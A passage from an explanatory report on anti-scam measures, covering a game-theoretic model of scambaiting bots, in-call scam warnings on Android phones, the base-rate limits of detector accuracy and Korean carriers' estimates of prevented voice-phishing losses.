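Here *v* is the chance that a real victim would produce the signal and *b* is the chance that a bot would. For a red signal, the researchers set these at 5% and 30%. Suppose the scammer expects 30% of targets to be bots, so he starts with *p* = 0.70, and then sees red. The top of the fraction is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and the bottom is 0.035 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.125. The new *p* is 0.28, so one red signal cuts his confidence from 70% to 28%. A green signal, which victims give 70% of the time and bots 20%, would raise it to 89%.

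Account details are the most important information for a bot to get, but asking for them is also the question most likely to expose it. Pressing for them raises the bot's chance of producing a red signal from 30% to about 52%.

The scammer weighs this risk against his payoffs. He gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn spent on a bot, and loses 20 for giving up. The researchers worked out a strategy for each side that is the best response to the other's, then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. The table shows what happens as the share of bots among the scammer's contacts rises. Values marked "about" follow from the other figures.

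| Bots among targets | Bot conversations that reveal an account | Accounts revealed per 1,000 targets | Scammer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | about 20 | Profit |
| 10% | about 39% | 39 | Profit |
| 30% | 22.9% | about 69 | Profit |
| 45% | about 18% | 81 | Profit |
| 80% | 3.5% | about 28 | Loss |

Scamming becomes unprofitable when bots make up 55–60% of targets. At 30% bots, the scammer earns about 53 points from the average real victim and loses about 32 on the average bot. If those amounts stayed fixed, he would break even at 62% bots. The actual threshold is a little lower because he changes his behavior as bots spread. The share of conversations he gives up on rises from less than 1% with 5% bots to 77.6% with 80% bots.

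Bots lower a scammer's income because he reaches fewer real victims in the same number of conversations. They hardly protect the victims he does reach, about half of whom pay him over most of the range tested. He can make up for the lost income by contacting more people. When the researchers spread the same bots among eight times as many targets, his earnings per conversation nearly doubled.

Satyam and colleagues present the thresholds as properties of their model, not forecasts. The model favors the scammer by assigning no cost to talking to a real victim, although real scammers spend weeks on people who never pay. Adding that cost would make scamming unprofitable at a lower share of bots. The model favors the bots by assuming that the scammer has to retire every exposed account and can't replace it. With 50 accounts and 1,000 contacts a day, he runs out of accounts in less than a day,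 which wouldn't happen to a real operation.

The researchers also conclude that bots win the arms race if both sides improve at the same pace, but their "equal pace" path puts the bots ahead at every step after the start. On scales from 0 to 1, it pairs a score of 0.25 for the scammer's detection with 0.50 for the bot's mimicry, and then 0.50 with 0.75. It therefore can't show what happens when the two sides stay level.

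The model's general pattern is more believable than its exact thresholds. To make scams unprofitable by wasting scammers' time, bots must make up more than half of all targets in the model. CommBank has 12,500 bots in a country of more than 25 million people, although planting their numbers on scammers' lists gets them more than their share of calls. Collecting accounts from scammers can work with few bots, and each bot gets more out of scammers when bots are rare. Cheaper AI conversation would widen the gap between the two strategies. When the researchers cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, he stopped giving up early, and the share of bot conversations that revealed an account rose from 21.8% to 32.1%.

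### What happens to a reported account

An account number prevents a loss only if a bank acts on it before the next victim pays and the scammer can't switch to another account. The email system's operators passed what they learned to the authorities and financial institutions through channels such as FS-ISAC, a network in which banks share threat information. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many accounts the banks closed, how long it took, or whether victims lost less as a result. ReverseAU reports that the intelligence work around CommBank's bots focuses on mule accounts, but neither the bank nor Apate.ai appears to have published figures on account closures or a comparison of losses.

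The bots may obtain account details too slowly. In the email deployment, a tenth of the disclosures took more than 18.9 days, and the scammer could have given the same account to many real victims in the meantime. The dead email addresses also suggest that scammers discard some of their tools quickly. If they discard bank accounts as quickly, banks will often close ones that are already out of use.

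Banks also can't treat a bot's report as proof. A scammer who suspects they are talking to a bot could name an innocent person's account to get it frozen. A more cautious response is for a bank to hold or question its own customers' payments to a reported account. This could protect those customers even when the account is at another bank that has done nothing.

Banks could answer much of this from their own records. For each account a bot reported, they could publish whether it was still open, how soon they froze it, and how much money arrived before and after the report. That would show whether the information comes in time to be useful, but not whether the scammers moved their victims to a different account.

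### Legal and ethical limits

Scambaiting bots deceive people, some of whom may not be scammers. Chatterbox replies only to people who write first, and stops replying if they do. A person approves the first ten exchanges and ends any conversation that doesn't look like a scam. The university's review board approved the deception and waived the usual consent requirement. The email system contacts people itself, so it depends more on having the right addresses.

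A scammer may be a victim of forced labor, which makes O2's published recordings of exasperated callers less funny. The owner of a mule account may also have been duped, for instance by a fake job offer. They could lose access to their own money when a bank freezes the account.

The law varies from country to country. Hopkins and Legarth say Daisy's team took legal advice on European data-protection rules and on scammers' rights, and went ahead because the callers were committing crimes. Siadati and colleagues say the company behind the email system complied with US law, and they cite earlier work that warns operators to set clear boundaries and avoid entrapment. O2 advises the public against scambaiting and asks people to forward suspicious calls and texts to 7726.

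## Phones that warn of a scam during a call

A warning during a call can reach victims before they lose money, even if they suspect nothing and haven't agreed on a safe word. Getting money back afterwards is much harder. South Korean financial firms froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2021, but the share of stolen money returned to victims fell from 35.9% to 26.3%, according to Choi (2026), in iNews24. In many cases, the scammers had moved the money before the firms froze the accounts.

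### From call audio to alert

Google's Scam Detection analyzes calls on some Android phones. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page, and the launch announcement, Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, describe how it works:

1. The owner turns the feature on in the phone app's settings. It is off by default.
2. A call arrives from someone who isn't in her contacts. The feature never runs on calls with contacts, and it covers only those other calls that could be scams.
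3. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards, to let both people know that the feature is on.
4. Software on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of scams, such as a demand for gift cards to complete a delivery. It doesn't judge whether the voice is synthetic.
5. If a scam seems likely, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. The owner can end the call or tap "Not a scam".

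The Pixel 9 and later models detect scams with Gemini Nano, a Google AI model small enough to run on a phone. Older Pixels use simpler models, which did worse in Google's tests. Detection runs on the phone, which doesn't save the call's audio or transcript or send them anywhere.

Few people can use Scam Detection yet. According to the help page, it works on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States, and on the Pixel 9 and later in Canada, Mexico, the UK, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, India, Japan, Singapore and Australia, except for the cheaper 9a and 10a, which have it only in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, also only in the United States. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*, found signs in Google's code that Xiaomi phones may be next. Simons (2026),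 in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, reports a much wider expansion in October 2026, but it covered chat notifications instead of calls.

Scam Detection doesn't analyze calls from contacts, so it will presumably miss a scammer who spoofs a grandson's number to call his grandmother. Android's fake call detection, which checks with the contact's own phone, is meant for that case. Scam Detection is more useful when the scammer calls from an unfamiliar number and claims to be the grandson on a borrowed phone.

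Another gap is that Scam Detection covers only incoming calls, according to Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026). Someone who finds a scammer's number in a search result and dials it gets no warning. Google's beta software has a setting for outgoing calls, but Google hasn't announced a release.

The beep also alerts the scammer to the feature. He may hang up, which would protect the victim, or have an explanation ready for any warning that follows.

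### A 30-second pause in the banking app

Google's other warning appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. It doesn't analyze the conversation. Scammers who pose as bank staff ask for screen sharing so they can see account details or talk the victim through a transfer.

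The warning lets the victim end the call and stop sharing her screen with one tap. If she wants to carry on, she has to wait 30 seconds. Google intends the pause to break the sense of urgency the scammer has created. Google began testing the warning in the UK in 2025 and has extended it to most major UK banks. It has also started pilots in Brazil and India, and in December 2025 it began one in the United States with Cash App and JPMorganChase. The warning works on Android 11 or later.

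False alarms should be rare, because few legitimate calls involve a stranger, a shared screen and a banking app. But the warning misses many scams. A grandmother who sends bail money without sharing her screen won't see it, and neither will someone who has saved a fake investment adviser's number to their contacts.

In December 2026, Google made Android prevent people from turning on developer options during a call with an unknown contact, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026). Scammers use these advanced settings to weaken a phone's security. The block protects even victims who would have ignored a warning.

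### Google's evidence

In *Staying One Step Ahead*, Google describes an IT professional in California who got a call that appeared to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. When a Scam Detection warning appeared, he hung up, checked his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. The warning led him to check the caller's story through another channel, which is the best result it could have. However, Google chose which story to publish, so this one may not be typical.

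The broader evidence is thin. At launch, Google said the alerts had made people more cautious and helped them avoid scams, citing its own research and a survey of people testing the feature. It gave no figures, and people who volunteer to test a scam warning are likely to think well of it.

Google reports that the UK pilot of the banking-app warning helped "thousands" of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. On the four grades of evidence, this counts at best as evidence of behavior in the field without a comparison group. Google doesn't report how many people saw the warning and carried on, how many of the calls were scams, or how many of the scammers called back.

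The comparisons that Google paid for provide little evidence about either warning. The security firm Leviathan compared four phones in February 2025 and gave Google's Pixel 9 Pro the highest score, but it assessed only features that are on by default, which excludes Scam Detection for calls. In a YouGov survey, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week. This result is about texts, not calls, relies on users' memory, and compares people who may differ in more than their choice of phone.

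### Why "95% accurate" says little

A scam detector can miss scams or flag legitimate calls, so it needs two measures. Its sensitivity is the share of scam calls that trigger a warning, and its specificity is the share of legitimate calls that don't. Suppose both are 95% and 100 of every 100,000 calls are scams.

The detector warns on 95 of the 100 scams. It also warns on 5% of the 99,900 legitimate calls, or 4,995 calls. Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings, or 1.9%, are correct. A phone that never gave a warning would classify about 99.9% of the calls correctly, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector.

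Screening out calls from contacts helps because it removes many legitimate calls and few scams. If 90% of the legitimate calls and none of the scams come from contacts, 9,990 legitimate calls remain. False alarms then fall to about 500, and about one warning in six is correct. If the detector's specificity also rises to 99.5%, false alarms fall to about 50, and about two warnings in three are correct. Scam calls that spoof a contact's number would also be screened out, reducing the 95 correct warnings.

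The false-alarm rate matters because people who keep getting wrong warnings learn to dismiss them. Banks have the same problem when they screen payments. The fraud systems of five large South Korean banks flagged 1.11 million suspicious transactions in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). The banks took temporary action on 157,000 of them and confirmed 8,760 as fraud, or 0.8% of those flagged. Some of the rest may have been unconfirmed frauds, but most were probably ordinary payments.

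If a test contains too many scams, its results can hide how many of a model's warnings would be false in everyday use. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on 571 real Korean scam calls in which criminals posed as prosecutors. Half of the conversations in their data were scams. Their best model was 98% accurate and wrongly flagged about 2% of the legitimate conversations. At the same error rates, if 100 out of 100,000 calls were scams, only about 5% of its warnings would be right. A much smaller model, closer to what a phone can run, was 94% accurate and wrongly flagged about 12% of legitimate conversations.

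In every legitimate conversation, a police officer issued a genuine summons, which is unusually hard to tell from a fake prosecutor's call. Both models might give fewer false alarms on everyday calls, but the test didn't include any.

### Whether a warning makes people suspicious

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment, published in January 2026, on how warnings affect people. They assigned 98 participants to three groups. Everyone heard and read the same 40-line scripted call from a scammer posing as a prosecutor, and rated their suspicion at each of five stages. One group got no warnings, and another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. For the third group, an AI model predicted at every stage what the scammer would say next.

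| Stage of the call | Stepwise AI warnings | One warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake case introduced | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| Victim's supposed involvement | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| "Recorded investigation" set up | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Request for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Notice of a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The differences among the three groups were statistically significant only at the last two stages. In every group, suspicion fell as the caller set up his official-sounding investigation, then rose sharply when he asked about money.

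The researchers conclude that stepwise warnings work better than a single warning, which they say has only a temporary effect. They found no significant overall difference between the group with one warning and the group with none. But three of the five stages came before the single warning, so an average over the whole call would hide much of its effect. At the final stage, people who had seen one warning were still 1.2 points more suspicious than those who had seen none, and only 0.1 points less suspicious than those who had seen warnings throughout. One well-timed warning may therefore raise suspicion almost as much as repeated warnings.

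Participants knew that the caller might be a scammer, which explains why even the group without warnings started at 5.07. They had no money at stake, and the researchers measured their suspicion but not whether they would hang up. The experiment also didn't include a call from a real prosecutor, so it can't show whether the warnings would make people distrust honest callers.

### How Korean carriers estimate the losses they prevent

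South Korea is a good place to check whether scam warnings during calls affect losses. Two of its three mobile carriers have offered them since late 2024 or early 2025, and police publish national losses from "voice phishing", the Korean term for phone scams.

KT launched its service on January 22, 2025, in a free app that customers of any carrier can use. The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that the service flagged 1,528 calls in its first two months. KT confirmed 392 of them as scams because the phone number was on a police blacklist or the caller was impersonating a prosecutor or police officer. KT multiplied 392 by 41 million won, the average loss per case in 2024, to estimate that it had prevented losses of 16 billion won.

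KT also claimed an accuracy of 90.3%, but only 26% of the flagged calls were confirmed scams. Some of the others may have been scams too, though KT acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debts. A rate of 26% would be respectable for a detector of something so rare. The larger problem is that the multiplication uses the average loss of people who fell for a scam. This assumes that everyone who got a flagged call would have lost that much, but most people who get scam calls pay nothing.

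In July 2025 KT added two checks that Google's feature doesn't have. One compares the caller's voice with recordings of known scammers, and the other looks for synthetic speech. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition and Deep Voice* reports that KT analyzed 14.6 million calls in the first half of the year with 91.6% accuracy, and estimated that it had prevented 71 billion won in losses. If that accuracy meant a false alarm on 8.4% of legitimate calls, KT would have raised more than a million false alarms in six months, so it probably defines accuracy differently.

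KT has also agreed to tell banks about the scam calls it detects, so that they can monitor an account or block a withdrawal. That could protect a victim who ignores the warning on her phone.

LG Uplus offers an AI call assistant, ixi-O, which analyzes live calls, checks for synthetic voices, and gives spoken and visual warnings. GSMA's *LG Uplus*, a case study by the mobile industry's trade association, reports that the assistant has flagged about 2,000 suspicious calls a month since November 2024. The synthetic-voice check detected more than 5,500 calls in its first month and prevented an estimated 290 billion won in losses. If the estimate covers those calls, it averages about 53 million won per call, close to a typical victim's entire loss. For comparison, South Korea as a whole lost 642.1 billion won to scams in the first half of 2025, or about 107 billion a month.

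LG Uplus's largest estimate comes from tracing malicious apps, not from call warnings. These apps can redirect a victim's calls, block incoming ones and make the scammers' number look like that of the police. The company traced the servers that control the apps and found about 33,000 customers whose phones had connected to those servers in 2025. It gave the information to the police, who visited suspected victims at home. Digital Today reports that the company calculated its estimate of 1.8 trillion won by multiplying the number of these customers by 53.84 million won, the average loss per victim.

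The estimate assumes that all 33,000 people would have lost the average amount. According to Choi, the country's voice-phishing losses reached a record 1.2578 trillion won in 2025, which at the same average loss is about 23,000 victims. For the estimate to be right, one carrier would have had to stop more people from paying than actually paid in the whole country. This isn't impossible, and warning someone whose phone a gang controls is clearly worthwhile even if the estimate is too high.

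### What happened to Korean losses

Voice phishing losses then fell 53%, from 776.6 billion won in the first seven months of 2025 to 361.4 billion in the same months of 2026, according to police figures reported by Edaily (2026) on August 25. Cases fell 46%, from 14,707 to 7,940. Lee (2026), in Newsway, reported that the fall in losses had reached 57.5% by the end of September. These are reported losses rather than estimates of what might have happened, so they are much better evidence that fewer people were losing money.

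They don't show why. Park (2026), in ZDNet Korea, describes a government campaign that introduced or expanded many measures at about the same time:

- **Number blocking:** Since November 2025, police, carriers and Samsung have been able to cut off a number used for scams within 10 minutes, where it used to take two or three days. They had blocked 115,088 numbers by early September 2026.
- **Reporting:** A new response center takes reports at all hours and answers 98% of them, up from about 60% under the old weekday service.
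- **Data sharing:** Banks, carriers and investigators shared 463,000 pieces of information about suspected scams from October 2025 to July 2026, and used them to freeze accounts and block numbers.
- **Enforcement:** Police arrested 38,577 suspects in the first seven months of 2026, and another 16,917 people for supplying tools such as mule accounts and phones. Abroad, authorities arrested 405 members of scam groups from October 2025 to July 2026.
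- **Blocking malicious links and apps:** New systems block harmful websites, texts from falsified numbers and the installation of malicious apps on Android phones.
- **Phone warnings:** Since December 2025, Samsung phones and the phone apps of all three carriers have warned people about suspicious calls as they happen.

The timing suggests that warnings did not start the fall in losses. Losses kept rising until September 2025, when KT's and LG Uplus's warnings had already been available for months. Losses began to fall in October, two months before the wider launch on Samsung phones and all three carriers. Warnings may still have contributed to the fall. Kim Arin (2026) reports in Herald Business that losses in August 2026 were 76% lower than a year earlier, but number blocking, arrests and account freezes also continued during those months.

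The government estimates that data sharing prevented 66.4 billion won of losses, about a seventh of the fall in losses from October to July. There is no similar estimate for the other measures. The fall also looks larger because 2026 is compared with a record year rather than a typical one. Some criminals may have moved to investment and romance scams, which the government is now targeting separately.

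It is easy to give a single measure too much credit for a fall in scam cases. In a local education program, Toss Bank and the police trained 3,426 people at 70 institutions, and cases in the areas covered fell 52.9% from June to September 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Ji (2026), in Insight. But cases fell almost as much in the country as a whole, by 50.2% from January to September.
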